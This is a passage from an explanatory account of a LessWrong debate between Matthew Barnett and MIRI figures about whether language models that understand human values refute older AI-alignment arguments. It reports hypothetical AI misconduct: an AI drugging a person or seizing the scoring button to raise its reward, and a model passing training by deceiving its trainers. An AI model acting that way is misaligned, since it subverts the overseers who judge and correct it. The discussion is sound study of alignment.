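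Another LessWrong member wrote a summary of MIRI's position and estimated that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would have accepted it as readily in 2016 as in 2023. Barnett answered that nobody could prove what they would have said in 2016. Although MIRI published a lot, much of what its people said to each other is missing from the record, and Yudkowsky wished that their old conversations "were archived to a common place" so that he could search them for the distinction between prediction and preference.

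### What it implies about language models

Even if everyone agreed on the history, they would still have to decide whether having a machine that can state human values makes it easier to build one that pursues them.

Barnett thought it does, because a pointer to a complicated thing can be simple. If human values took 13,333 bits to describe and developers could reliably control only 500 bits of a machine's goals, they could not enter the values directly. But if a trustworthy function representing those values already existed on a computer, a reference to it might take only 100 bits, which the developers could enter.

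Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal. If developers control none of the bits that specify the goal, they cannot reliably give an AI even a short one, since a machine that picked its goal at random would hit on a particular 100-bit goal about once in 10³⁰ attempts. He added that the function that scores the AI's behavior has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If the score comes from a person pressing a button, the AI may find that it can score higher by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett expected people to keep control of the judging, partly because evaluating work is usually easier than producing it.

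The dispute is therefore largely about how much control developers have over what a model tries to do. Cubefox and Barnett both argued that language models not only understand instructions but also carry them out as people intend. Gwern Branwen, who investigated the tank story, had found an exception. Every week for about a year, Branwen asked ChatGPT for a poem that did not rhyme, and it kept producing rhymes, although it could correctly identify which words rhymed. An older model, which OpenAI had not trained on people's ratings of its answers, wrote unrhymed poems without trouble. The fault, present in the models of early 2024, was harmless and nobody at OpenAI wanted it, but it shows that training can stop a model from acting on what it knows.

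When a machine would learn to understand language also matters. In 2010 another LessWrong member wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." The remark was about how quickly AI would progress, not safety. But if a machine learned English only just before it became unstoppable, its makers would have no time to use its understanding to shape its goals. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected GPT-4's command of language so early, and that this had changed some of their views about AI.

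One commenter on the 2007 essay thought the important change was that people had built machines that understand human values before building machines that could kill everyone, so they could now train the machines to act on that understanding. The commenter warned that a machine could pass such training either because it cared about those values or because it was deceiving its trainers. MIRI's old distinction between understanding and caring therefore still applies, though MIRI's critics can now propose a method they lacked in 2007.

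Barnett asked Yudkowsky how capable an AI would have to be before the problems in the 2007 essay appeared. As a test case, he offered a model that matches a top-1% human at long computer tasks but still follows instructions as intended and lets people shut it down. Whether such a model would refute Yudkowsky depends on what he predicted, and the essay gives no capability threshold.

### Who held the old view

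In LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, one reviewer of Barnett's post suggested that the dispute had been about the wrong people. The reviewer wrote that "we", meaning the whole community, had changed its mind. In 2007, the reviewer said, the community thought it impossible to get even approximate human values into a convenient form safely, because only a superintelligence could do it and a superintelligence would kill everyone. The reviewer said that by 2023 a language model had done it without killing anyone. The reviewer also thought that middle-aged people find it hard to notice when they have changed their minds, and called the note on the 2007 essay implausible.

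Another comment on Barnett's post argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 would know their content better than someone who read them in 2008 and was relying on memory. This is true of the wording, but the 2008 reader may know more about which arguments Yudkowsky was answering.

Barnett also moved towards blaming the community. A year after his post, he restated his main point as a claim about "a common belief among people theorizing about AI safety around 2015", particularly on LessWrong. He wrote that they had imagined an AI that would follow its stated goal literally, with disastrous results, and that language models do not behave like that. He stood by the original post but regretted its careless wording, and agreed with Seth Herd, another reviewer, that the post was "important but not well executed". Herd thought the discussion had "essentially failed to make progress".

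The community's belief is harder to document than MIRI's. Well before Barnett's post, a LessWrong writer tried, in a series on value learning, to clarify what he called the Misspecified Goal Argument, which holds that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal would be catastrophic. He had heard the argument mostly in conversation, and a brief search turned up no good citation. He assumed by default that it was the main reason people outside MIRI who shared its outlook worried about AI, but he was unsure whether the same was true of MIRI's own staff.

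If he was right, Barnett and MIRI may each have remembered real arguments. MIRI's staff would have been remembering their own beliefs, and Barnett would have been remembering what people around them commonly thought they believed. The published record contains much less of what those people thought, because most people never write up their views.

The problem remained in November 2025, when Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there was "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the people who worry about AI safety. They chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's new book instead. In March and May 2026, people were still linking to the old essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, when discussing written constitutions that set out in ordinary language how an AI model should behave.

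During the argument in 2024, a LessWrong member suggested that Yudkowsky had spent so many years answering bad arguments that he now mistook better ones for them. Yudkowsky replied that he would like a system in which people paid to put forward the arguments they most wanted him to answer. He also wished it had existed 24 years earlier, so that everyone could see what he had been arguing against.
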